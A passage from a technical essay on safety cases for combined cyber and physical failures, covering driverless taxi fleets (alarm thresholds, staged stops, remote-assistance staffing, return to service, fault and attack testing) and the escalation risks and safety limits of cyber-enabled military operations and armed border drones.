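The attacker's remaining option is to provoke a stop at a harmful moment, as in the earlier example of the emergency brake in a junction. A lower threshold makes this easier because the attacker has to fake less evidence, but a higher one lets the attacker do more without triggering a response. Repeated false alarms may also persuade the company to raise the threshold before the real attack. No fixed threshold protects against all of these tactics.

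### Judging the channels together

A joint threshold combines the evidence from several channels. Suppose each of two channels raises an alarm only when its readings multiply the odds of an attack by at least 100, from 10⁻⁵ to 0.001. An attacker keeps the factor for each channel at 30, so neither alarm sounds. If the readings are independent, the combined evidence multiplies the odds by 900, bringing them to 0.009, nine times the threshold.

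Multiplying the readings is wrong if an innocent event can raise both, as the power cut does, so the developer has to measure how the channels vary together in ordinary service, in bad weather and during blackouts. A joint threshold will also cause some needless stops that separate thresholds would avoid.

The program that combines the evidence becomes another shared item in the dependency table. An attacker who controlled it could suppress alarms from both channels. The taxi should therefore also keep the separate thresholds, so that the joint threshold can add a reason to stop but never cancel one.

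The argument for joint thresholds is stronger than the evidence that they work in practice. Frempong-Kore and colleagues identify the gap that joint thresholds would fill but did not test one. Waymo uses a simple version, an alert for a sudden rise in confirmation requests across its whole fleet. The alert could detect a surge that seems unremarkable in any one car, but the company has not reported how it performed in a second large blackout.

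### Degrading in stages

Besides carrying on or stopping immediately, the taxi can slow down or drive to a safe place before it stops. The same reasoning gives a threshold for each response if the developer estimates the loss it causes when it isn't needed and the share of harm it prevents. This table uses invented values and a C_miss of 1,000.

| Response | Cost if needless | Harm prevented | Best when the probability of danger is |
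|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | None | Below 0.0002 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 50% | 0.0002 to 0.002 |
| Pull over at the next safe place | 1 | 95% | 0.002 to 0.07 |
| Stop at once in the lane | 5 | 100% | Above 0.07 |

For example, slowing down is better than carrying on when 500p, the expected harm it prevents, exceeds 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives a threshold of 0.0002. For the three results from the alarm example, the taxi pulls over at 0.004, slows down at 0.0004 and carries on at 0.00008.

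Each extra stage adds a mode to test, along with the transitions into and out of it. An attacker might keep a fleet in a slower mode for hours without triggering a stop. Limiting the time allowed in that mode helps against this, and is also useful after accidental faults. With the earlier β of 0.05, ten hours of driving on one channel carry about as much risk of a missed obstacle as 200 hours on both, if the taxi keeps its usual speed.

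*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* distinguishes fail-degraded from fail-safe responses, which are easy to confuse in a safety case. After a fault, a fail-degraded system still does its job, but less well, while a fail-safe system stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition. Both must remain in a safe state, meaning that their risk is not unreasonable. A taxi that slows down after losing its monitor therefore counts as fail-degraded only if the developer can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

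Regulators have given little guidance on partial failures. Kröger and Brettin note that the rules do not cover, for example, the loss of a backup power supply. They describe research proposals that would let a vehicle continue under narrower conditions, such as driving more slowly in freezing weather. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and Zhang, 2025) likewise proposes a verifiable method for gracefully degrading decision and control responsibilities.

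Both moving and waiting can go wrong. *When Stopping Fails* describes a case in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and an automated vehicle then dragged the pedestrian. A procedure for pulling over should therefore include a check for anyone under or beside the car. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that about a dozen cars got stuck in holiday traffic, some until their batteries ran out and they needed towing. A waiting taxi should keep enough charge to reach a safe place.

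### Stopping without a network

A taxi that depends on remote advice needs a response that works when the advice stops. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site its software cannot handle. A remote operator starts guiding it through, but the connection deteriorates halfway. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the software is outside the conditions it was built for, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a suitable stop.

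The paper proposes allowing remote operation of a taxi only where the taxi can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a dedicated system. The safety case then depends on that manoeuvre instead of on a radio link, whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee, according to the paper. This restricts where the taxi can go and requires it to carry equipment that still works when the main system cannot handle a situation. The paper demonstrates the approach with a worked example, so the approach still needs road tests.

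Kröger and Brettin suggest a related restriction. Perhaps the vehicle should not drive on a stretch of road where the only possible stop would be unacceptable, even if it can handle the road in normal conditions. For the taxi, this could rule out a long tunnel with no shoulder.

Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle may stop. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably a level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

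China has moved towards requiring local fallback. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the Wuhan stoppage, describes the draft national standard that officials completed in June. Under the draft, a vehicle must respond reasonably using its own systems if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*, published in The Standard, reports that the final version takes effect on 1 July 2027.

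The same commentary states that the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Baidu had not published the cause by September, but if the commentary is right, Wuhan is a good example of the problem. The case for local fallback doesn't depend on why the Wuhan cars stopped, since a developer can test what happens when the connection is lost by cutting the link to a moving car on a closed track.

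### Stopping a fleet in waves

If the company decides to withdraw its taxis, it can stagger the stops. Suppose both braking channels may have failed across the fleet. Withdrawing all 800 taxis at a steady rate over half an hour would expose them to about two demands, half as many as if they all stayed out for that time.

If both channels have certainly failed, two missed obstacles are too many and the taxis should stop immediately. But if the probability that both have failed is only 0.004, the expected number of missed obstacles is 0.008, which may be better than blocking streets across the city. Staggering the stops therefore suits weak evidence of danger, or a danger that grows slowly.

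Waymo used a version of this in San Francisco. According to Waymo, it told its cars to pull over and park so that they could return to depots "in waves" without adding to the congestion, but there was no comparison with another method. Kröger and Brettin also warn that a road shoulder may not have enough space for several vehicles. They mention research on "concerted" manoeuvres, in which vehicles coordinate their stops, but this would need some form of communication that still works after the original failure.

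Emergency orders can conflict with a staggered stop. California's new rules let officials order a company to keep its vehicles out of an area because of a fire or another emergency. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or detour, according to The Robot Report. It needs to plan routes in advance so that the departing taxis do not all take the same street. It also has to check that the order is genuine, since an attacker could use a false one to move many taxis at a chosen time.

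### Keeping staff free for urgent requests

Staggering the stops spreads out requests for help, but some requests cannot wait. In the earlier queueing example, 10 staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout initially produces 50. Suppose one request in 20 is urgent, for example because a taxi is blocking an ambulance. In a single queue, an urgent request would eventually wait more than 20 minutes with the others.

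The company could reserve three of the 10 staff for urgent requests. Under the same queueing assumptions, about 97% of these requests would get an answer within 30 seconds, even at the start of the blackout. With two staff reserved, about 77% would. Other requests would wait longer. With three staff reserved, the number of taxis waiting would settle at about 560 instead of 480.

Moving urgent requests to the front of a single queue would work even better, with an average wait of three or four seconds, but a flood of requests falsely marked as urgent would make this fail. A team that answers only a dedicated telephone line for emergency services is harder to overload with requests from cars, provided the company does not reassign the team when the main queue grows.

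California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces a requirement to respond to calls from first responders on this line within 30 seconds. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told the city that it had increased training for hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems. But SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity or to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles. The staffing figures quoted earlier do not show how many people are free for urgent calls.

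Shanghai's approach for test and demonstration vehicles is much more expensive. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists a default of one remote safety officer per vehicle, which officials may relax to one for every three. Companies must also send somebody to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. At one officer for every three vehicles, the example fleet would need 267 officers. That would be more than enough people to answer 50 requests a minute, although supervising vehicles is a different job from answering their requests.

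Adding staff at one site would not help if that site lost its connection. In an article carried by the Cyprus Mail (2026), Missy Cummings argues that the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The backup should not share the main site's power or network, and its staff need practice with the same urgent cases. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training and assessing remote assistants, which a company could extend to exercises with an overloaded queue.

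### Returning to service

A taxi should not restart merely because its alarms have stopped. In the example, each alarm stays silent four times out of five during an attack, so two silent alarms reduce the odds of an attack by only about a third. If the odds were 0.004 when the taxi stopped, they are still about 0.0026, above the stopping threshold of 0.001.

A compromised taxi would probably fail a stronger check. Suppose the company restores the software from a separate clean copy, then tests whether the monitor responds to an obstacle. If a compromised taxi would pass only once in 100 attempts, and a healthy one would almost always pass, then passing lowers the odds that the taxi is compromised from 0.004 to 0.00004. The threshold for restarting should be lower than the one for stopping, or small changes in the evidence could make the taxi stop and start repeatedly. Kröger and Brettin point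 out that a car that moves off after standing still for some time can confuse other drivers.

Existing rules differ on who should approve the return. The EU rule described earlier allows a vehicle's own checks to confirm that the cause has gone, but Kröger and Brettin cite a 2024 ISO standard that always requires a person to be involved. In Germany and Switzerland, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the remote operator has to approve it. If the vehicle cannot move by itself, Swiss rules require a driver on site.

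Human approval is a useful check on one taxi, but it can create another queue when a whole fleet needs it. If 800 taxis each need 30 seconds of attention, 10 staff will take 40 minutes to release them all, even if nobody finds a problem. The company should release taxis in groups, starting with those that block emergency routes. If the same fault stopped them all, the company should confirm that it is gone before releasing any, because all 800 approvals could rely on the same mistaken information.

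Baidu's return to Wuhan was gradual. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that cars reappeared in outer districts in August, four months after the stoppage. Some users completed trips, while others waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage or explained what it had changed.

Starting with a few cars on quieter roads limits the harm if they stop again. But it does little to show that the fault is gone, because a small fleet may never put the same load on a shared server or the remote staff. Before expanding the service, the company should recreate the original conditions at full scale, for example by sending the staff simulated requests from 800 taxis while cutting the link to a group of cars on a test track.

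California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a safety case for driverless vehicles to describe what triggers remote assistance and how quickly staff respond, including the average and maximum communication delays. The safety case must also explain how the company tests its incident plans. The company should record how many taxis each test involves and repeat the test as the fleet grows.

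## When joint attacks affect decisions to use force

A government that finds a foreign intruder in its military networks rarely responds with force. It removes the intruder and perhaps expels a few diplomats. But if it finds the intruder while unidentified drones are crossing its border and someone is jamming its radar, officials may interpret the intrusion as the start of an attack.

That inference can go wrong in the same way as the taxi's reading of its two alarms. The neighbour may spy more and fly more drones whenever it holds a military exercise, so both signs can appear together without an attack. A government that treated them as independent evidence would overestimate the danger and might mobilise by mistake.

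### How a tolerated intrusion becomes alarming

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) explains how military operations can unintentionally escalate a conflict. The essay concerns nuclear weapons, but much of its reasoning applies to any force that depends on networks. A combined cyber and physical attack might lead to escalation in the same way.

1. **Information goes missing.** Jamming cuts the link to a patrol aircraft, and the intrusion makes commanders doubt the data they still receive. Acton points out that a cyberattack can look like a malfunction. In a crisis the opposite mistake is also likely, especially if operators would otherwise take the blame for the malfunction.
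2. **Time runs short.** Analysts may need days to learn whether a piece of malicious software can only copy data or can also do damage. Drones over the border may leave commanders only minutes.
3. **Nobody is sure who is responsible.** In February 1998, the United States discovered that somebody had hacked its military networks while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials assumed that Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.
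4. **Waiting starts to look dangerous.** If the intruder might be about to disable communications or missiles, a government that waits for better evidence could lose its ability to respond.

Acton adds that even an intrusion everybody recognises as spying can cause alarm, because the stolen data might help an enemy find and destroy hidden missiles. Malicious software can also spread by accident. Some US satellites and communications systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack aimed at the conventional forces could look like one aimed at the nuclear forces. A government that doubts it could detect a sophisticated cyberattack might conclude that one was under way even if it saw no sign of one.

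These arguments are plausible but rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. The 1998 case shows that officials under pressure can blame the wrong party, though that mistake did not lead to war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined Chinese and US leaders' views and their organisations' practices for cyber conflict, and concluded only that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed".

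### What surveys have found

Surveys suggest that the public reacts more calmly to cyberattacks than these arguments imply. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Schneider's slides for NSI (2018), a research company, describe what appears to be the same experiment. Members of the American public considered nine scenarios in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a US power plant caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The slides compare support for retaliatory air strikes across these scenarios.

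*Responding to Uncertainty* notes that the reason for the difference is unclear, since people react psychologically to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar ways. Doubt about who attacked may be part of the reason. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which 2,025 people chose between pairs of scenarios. In one scenario, for example, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States, and in the other, 40% certain that Britain had. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell.

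None of the nine power-plant scenarios combined types of attack, such as a cyberattack on the plant while foreign drones were overhead, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still be calm about a combined attack. It also measured public opinion, which may restrain a government over weeks but has little time to affect a decision made in an hour.

Past behaviour is consistent with the surveys and has a similar gap. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reports on two studies which found that states very rarely escalate a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional one. But an essay from the Institute for Defense Analyses, written during the Biden administration, noted that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) offers a way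 to reconcile the optimists and pessimists, which is that cyber operations can reduce tension in calm periods by giving states an option short of violence, but can make matters worse in an acute crisis. If so, a record drawn mostly from calm periods would be weak evidence of what would happen in an acute crisis.

### A wargame about nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest experiment on such a crisis, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The teams played at sites including military colleges and universities, and some played online. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

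The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber "exploit", a cyber "vulnerability", both or neither. A team with an exploit could probably stop its neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A team with a vulnerability learned that its neighbour could do the same to it.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
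|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the wargame described in Schneider's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), teams that had a cyber vulnerability but no cyber weapon were among the most restrained. They should have been the most dangerous if fear of losing control of their weapons made people strike first. Many of their players said the vulnerability had discouraged nuclear use, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. Schneider says that uncertainty about cyber operations confused players and slowed them down, while having a cyber weapon often made them more confident.

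That confidence affected their other plans. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described a campaign to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 19 of them combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes.

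The players chose to combine attacks. The researchers varied only the exploit and the vulnerability, and did not compare a combined attack with separate ones. The game also left out much of what worries Acton. The neighbour had openly invaded, and players knew who had access to their systems, so nobody had to decide whether an ambiguous intrusion was the start of a war. The vulnerable teams' restraint is good evidence against a simple "use it or lose it" reflex, but weak evidence about the risk of misreading an intrusion.

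The results also have limitations. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so 21% of a group is only about six teams. No opponent responded to the teams' plans, so the game could not show a spiral of retaliation. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be.

To protect themselves against the vulnerability, some teams planned to automate nuclear launches or let junior commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, even a cyberattack. These teams made their weapons harder to disable, but they also made an accidental launch more likely.

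Schneider's later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), suggests why network design matters. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but it is also a tempting target because an attacker can expect to disable much of it at once. A network with many routes is harder to disable, but if it carries both nuclear and ordinary traffic, an attacker may hit the nuclear traffic by mistake. Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous. The wargame fits that claim only loosely, because its exploit cut off control and did not falsify information.

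### How the law treats combined acts

International law sets two thresholds. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. On that view, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States holds instead that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. An intrusion that only copies data would not normally meet either threshold.

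The law is less clear on whether several small acts can add up to an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the court found that a series of incidents in the Gulf, taken together, did not amount to an armed attack on the United States, but it did not reject the idea of adding incidents together. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts applied existing law to cyber operations, would add incidents together if they are related, come from the same attacker or from attackers acting in concert, and have large enough effects in total.

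At their 2021 summit in Brussels, the NATO allies agreed that significant malicious cyber activities might, taken together, amount to an armed attack in some circumstances. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept says that a single cyber operation or a series of them could reach that level and lead the allies to invoke Article 5, their mutual defence clause. The allies have not said how many incidents would be enough. They decide case by case, and Article 5 lets each ally choose the action it considers necessary.

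For the government with drones on its border, who carried out the attacks is therefore a legal question as well as a practical one. It can count the drones, the jamming and the intrusion together only if somebody can connect them. Their timing is some evidence of a connection, but an opportunist could have chosen the same morning. Investigators could not link even the 2022 power cut in Ukraine to that day's missiles.

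Some attackers depend on this uncertainty. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) describes "hybrid" campaigns that combine violent and non-violent acts while staying below the threshold of armed conflict. Because such campaigns are continuous, the paper recommends a cumulative approach to deterrence, in which one incident does not mean that deterrence has failed. This approach gives a government a reason to keep a joint record of incidents over months and reduces the pressure to treat the latest one as decisive.

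### What a military safety case can claim

Suppose a state patrols its side of a disputed border with 40 armed drones. The developer can make and test claims about what the drones will do when their links or sensors fail, but it cannot promise that the neighbouring state will stay calm.

The US military has treated enemy interference as a safety problem since its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. A safety case that treats jamming only as a security matter would therefore be incomplete by the Pentagon's definition.

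**Lost communications.** The 2012 directive also required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets by themselves after losing contact. They could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected. For the border drones, that permission should expire, because a lorry travelling at 60 km/h could be five kilometres away after five minutes, and a different lorry could be in its place. The developer might claim that a drone without a link will not fire after a set time, and support the claim with tests that cut the link at every stage of an engagement.

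A drone that loses contact might be programmed to fly home on its own side of the border. This is safe only if it can locate itself relative to the border, and the event that jams its radio may also disrupt satellite positioning. The relevant figure is the chance that the drone's position is wrong when its link is down, which could be far higher than on an ordinary day. The drone needs a second way to find its position, and should keep its weapons disabled if the two methods give different positions.

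**Human authorisation.** An operator who approves a strike using only the drone's own camera cannot correct for what that camera misses, just as the taxi's remote staff cannot correct for what its cameras miss. The developer should claim in the safety case that the operator has evidence from at least one source that does not share the drone's sensors or network. The developer should also show how many requests an operator can judge properly when all 40 drones report contacts at once.

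**Behaviour an opponent can recognise.** One drone turning for home looks harmless, but 40 drones converging on an airfield after a burst of jamming could look to an opponent like preparation for a raid. To reduce that risk, the drones could withdraw from the border along separate, published routes with their targeting radar off. An opponent cannot inspect the software, so years of consistent behaviour in exercises would be better evidence than a written assurance. Visible differences between armed and unarmed drones also help. Acton notes that a state with purely defensive aims would have strong reasons not to use armed drones to watch another state's nuclear forces, because the target could mistake surveillance for an attack. The developer could likewise keep its armed drones away from nuclear sites.

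All four limits make the drones less effective militarily, since an enemy who knows that jammed drones return home can easily clear them from the sky. Commanders will be tempted to let the drones keep fighting without a link, much as the wargame teams automated their nuclear weapons. The safety case should record who can remove a limit, for how long and under what conditions. A version of the software without the limits needs its own assessment.

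### Current US, UK and NATO policy

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update of DoD Directive 3000.09, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Its requirements include testing and, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the ability for humans to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must also use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

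A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A developer should therefore name the version its safety case relies on and repeat the check every year.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future, but a human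 who only monitors has less time to notice false data.

British policy is harder to compare because the definitions differ. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the US definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A 2017 British document reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Its 2022 successor relaxed the definition somewhat but still ruled out armed autonomous aircraft. In a separate policy statement that year, the Ministry of Defence opposed AI-enabled weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement".

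NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include appropriate human interaction with a system and the ability to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways. They do not cover what a drone should do when nobody can reach it to deactivate it. A safety case for an allied operation should therefore specify which functions the drone performs without a human, and for how long, rather than rely on the word "autonomous".

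### Whether machines make force more or less likely

Some critics fear that uncrewed systems lower the threshold for conflict. A government that risks no pilots may send aircraft where it would not have sent people, and its opponent may feel freer to shoot those aircraft down. The wargame offers indirect support for this concern, because many players chose the cyber exploit as a "less escalatory option" and then planned bolder attacks around it. Players might treat drones the same way, but the game did not test that.

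The opposing view is that losing a machine leaves more room for restraint than losing a crew. After Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike on Iranian targets, saying that the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. RUSI notes that the United States reportedly carried out cyberattacks on Iranian intelligence soon afterwards, which observers saw as measured retaliation. The case also partly supports the critics, since the loss of the drone, along with attacks on tankers, had brought the United States close to a strike.

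Both views could be right, because one is about how often incidents happen and the other is about how each incident ends. If drones made border incidents ten times as common and each one a third as likely to lead to fighting, the overall risk would still more than triple. The 2019 case is mainly evidence about how incidents end, and one case is not enough to settle even that question.

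## Writing the argument and reviewing it

The taxi's original safety case claimed that the taxi fails to brake on at most 1 demand in 1,000,000, because its driving system and monitor fail independently. But the two systems share a battery, an update server and the air in front of their sensors, so the developer needs a different argument.

### The argument for the taxi

The new top claim is that joint cyber and physical failures of the fleet are acceptably controlled in the city it serves. The claim covers an attacker who can reach one shared item, or the roadside near a car, and can choose when to act. For accidents, "acceptably" means both channels fail together on at most 1 demand in 10,000, a figure the developer has to agree on with the regulator. For attacks, the developer states what this attacker could do with each shared item instead of giving a rate.

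Five sub-claims support the top claim, and each has defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) phrases defeaters as clauses that begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The table uses the same form.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
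|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer searched thoroughly for shared causes | Dependency tables from two separate teams | Unless both teams relied on the same incomplete drawings |
| 2. The developer removed each shared cause or bounded its effect | Separate update routes; driving-system failures replayed to the monitor | Unless the replayed failures differ from those on the road |
| 3. Safety responses open no unacceptable route to harm | A computer search through attacks, faults and responses, repeated after every fix | Unless staff depart from the written procedure |
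| 4. Response thresholds work under joint failure | Alarm records from real power cuts; a fleet-wide outage drill | Unless the fleet has outgrown the drill |
| 5. Relevant changes trigger a review | A change log linked to the claims; an audit of past changes | Unless the change happens outside the company |

**Searching for shared causes.** Two teams that search separately can estimate how many shared items they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 18, with 15 on both lists. Together they have found 23, and the standard formula for such overlaps (20 × 18 / 15) gives an estimated total of 24. The formula assumes that the teams miss items independently. If both work from the same drawings, they will tend to miss the same items, and the true total is probably higher. The second team should therefore use other sources, such as maintenance records, supplier contracts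 and interviews with night staff.

Replaying 100 driving-system failures to the monitor can support the figure of 1 in 10,000, as calculated earlier. But the fleet would need 10 million hours of driving, or almost three and a half years, to produce 100 real failures, so most of the replayed failures will have to come from simulation or older software. The developer should compare the weather, lighting and types of obstacle in those failures with the conditions in the real failures it has.

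The layout of an argument can also hide a shared cause. *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process* (Šurković, Hanić et al.) presents a safety argument for a quarry with driverless load carriers. Under a single collision hazard, it lists six failures, including late detection of an object, lost commands and an emergency stop that does not work. One attack that floods a vehicle's internal network could cause all six, so the paper puts a single goal of stopping that attack beneath them. If each failure had its own branch, the same four countermeasures would appear six times and look like much more protection.

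This sub-claim is hardest to support against a roadside attacker. Researchers have built an object that hides a vehicle from cameras, lidar and radar at once. If the developer can't show that the monitor still detects a vehicle hidden this way, they must exclude this attack from the top claim and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable.

**Checking the safety responses.** The computer search covers the procedure as written, but staff may leave remote sessions open to save time, which would keep the monitor suspended. The developer can use session records to check how often this happens. If it checks 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds none left open, it can say with 95% confidence that staff leave fewer than about 1% open. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cyber security, defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or of a mitigation (EUR-Lex). Under that definition, a safety response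 that suspends the monitor belongs in the security analysis too.

**Testing the thresholds.** Test results from a small fleet may not hold for a larger one. In the earlier queueing example, the 10 staff could keep up with 320 taxis in a blackout, so a drill with 300 taxis would go well even though the staff could not cope with the full fleet of 800.

Šurković and colleagues expect a safety case that includes security to need more frequent review than one that covers only safety, because attackers adapt. They warn that an update could mean rebuilding the whole case. Linking each claim to the items it depends on reduces that work, since new lidar software would require review of only the claims linked to the lidar. Triggers for review should include new software, suppliers and cities, fleet growth, newly published attacks, and incidents at other companies. The developer also needs to repeat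 the dependency search at fixed intervals, because a phone company might move two masts onto one power supply without telling anyone.

The taxi's failures could still share a cause that nobody has thought of. The safety case should record this as an open defeater, along with the measures that would limit the harm, such as low speeds and a quick way to suspend the service.

### Testing faults together

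Two problems that are harmless separately can cause a collision together. Suppose an autonomous taxi is travelling at 50 km/h and would normally stop with 12 metres to spare. A network fault delays the braking command by half a second, which uses up 7 metres. A wet road increases the braking distance from 14 metres to 24, which uses up another 10. The taxi would pass a test of either problem alone, but with both it needs 5 metres more than it has.

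Official tests may not include this combination. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets out how driverless vehicles gain approval in the EU, requires authorities to check how the system reacts to a fault in "any individual unit" and to check some difficult scenarios, such as connectivity problems or an absent remote operator. But the original text, which the EU has since amended, does not specify that testers should combine a unit fault with one of these scenarios.

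To test a combination of faults, engineers simulate the cyber fault by delaying, removing or altering a signal, and create the physical fault by covering a lens, using a weak battery or wetting the track. They test first in simulation, then with the real computers on a bench, and finally with a real car on a closed track. The track tests should include some combinations that the simulation predicted would be safe, so that they can expose errors in the simulation.

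Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, because ten conditions with four settings each, such as four levels of rain or four lengths of network delay, already give more than a million. A method called pairwise testing chooses combinations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, which here takes about 30 tests. Covering every set of three settings takes several times as many. Pairwise testing would find a collision caused by network delay on a wet road, but could miss one that also requires a worn tyre.

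Engineers should use the dependency table to prioritize tests of faults that affect the same shared item, and of pairs in which one fault disables the backup for the other. They can then test a random sample of the remaining combinations. If 300 random combinations cause no collision, fewer than about 1% of the remainder are likely to be dangerous. That is reassuring about accidents if dangerous combinations are no more common on the road than in the sample. But 1% of a million is 10,000 combinations, and an attacker could cause a collision by finding any one of them.

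Engineers need separate tests for the timing of faults. If a momentary fault is dangerous only during the 0.2 seconds between detecting a pedestrian and sending the brake command, a 20-second test with the fault at a random moment has a 1% chance of hitting that interval. Engineers would need about 300 such runs for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They can avoid most of those runs by injecting faults just before, during and just after each change of state. For the taxi, these changes include detecting an obstacle, starting to brake, handing over to remote staff, restarting and installing an update.

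A search program can then adjust the timing in simulation, keeping the changes that reduce the taxi's stopping margin. This finds bad cases efficiently but does not show how common they are, because the search selects for small margins. The safety case should keep these results separate from those of the random tests, which can help estimate how often bad cases occur.

### Attack exercises and outage drills

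In an authorised attack exercise, security specialists try to do what the attacker assumption describes, with the company's written permission. Any test that could affect a moving vehicle should take place on a closed track, with no passengers in the vehicle. Someone also needs to be able to stop the vehicle without relying on the systems under attack.

An exercise can start outside the company's network or with control of one shared item, such as the update server. Starting outside tests the company's defences, but a team's failure to get in within two weeks is weak evidence that an attacker with two years would also fail. Starting with control of the server shows what would happen if the defences failed. This second kind of exercise usually gives better evidence for a safety case because it supports a conditional claim, which does not depend on the team's skill at breaking in.

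The team should choose when to attack, for example during a shift change or a simulated power cut. It should record which channels the attack affected, for how long, and when staff noticed. If staff took 30 hours to notice two disabled channels, instead of the 10 hours assumed earlier, the chance of a demand in that time would rise from 9.5% to 26%, and the developer would have to correct the safety case.

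A fleet-wide outage drill tests the people and shared services that single-car tests leave out. The company can run it like the full-scale return-to-service test suggested earlier, with simulated requests and a few disconnected cars on a track. It should hold at least one drill at a busy time without warning staff. Emergency dispatchers should take part, because they will call the company in a real blackout.

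The company should set the pass marks beforehand. For this fleet, they might require the company to answer every urgent call within 30 seconds, decide within five minutes whether to suspend the service, and leave no taxi on an emergency route for more than ten minutes. Later drills can also remove the main staff office or send the fleet a false blackout notice. A drill also has to match the fleet size the company plans for the following year, or growth will soon make the result obsolete.

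### What mileage can support

Driving without a joint failure is good evidence only for fairly modest claims. If joint failures happen at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To support a claimed rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough hours to make this chance no more than 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

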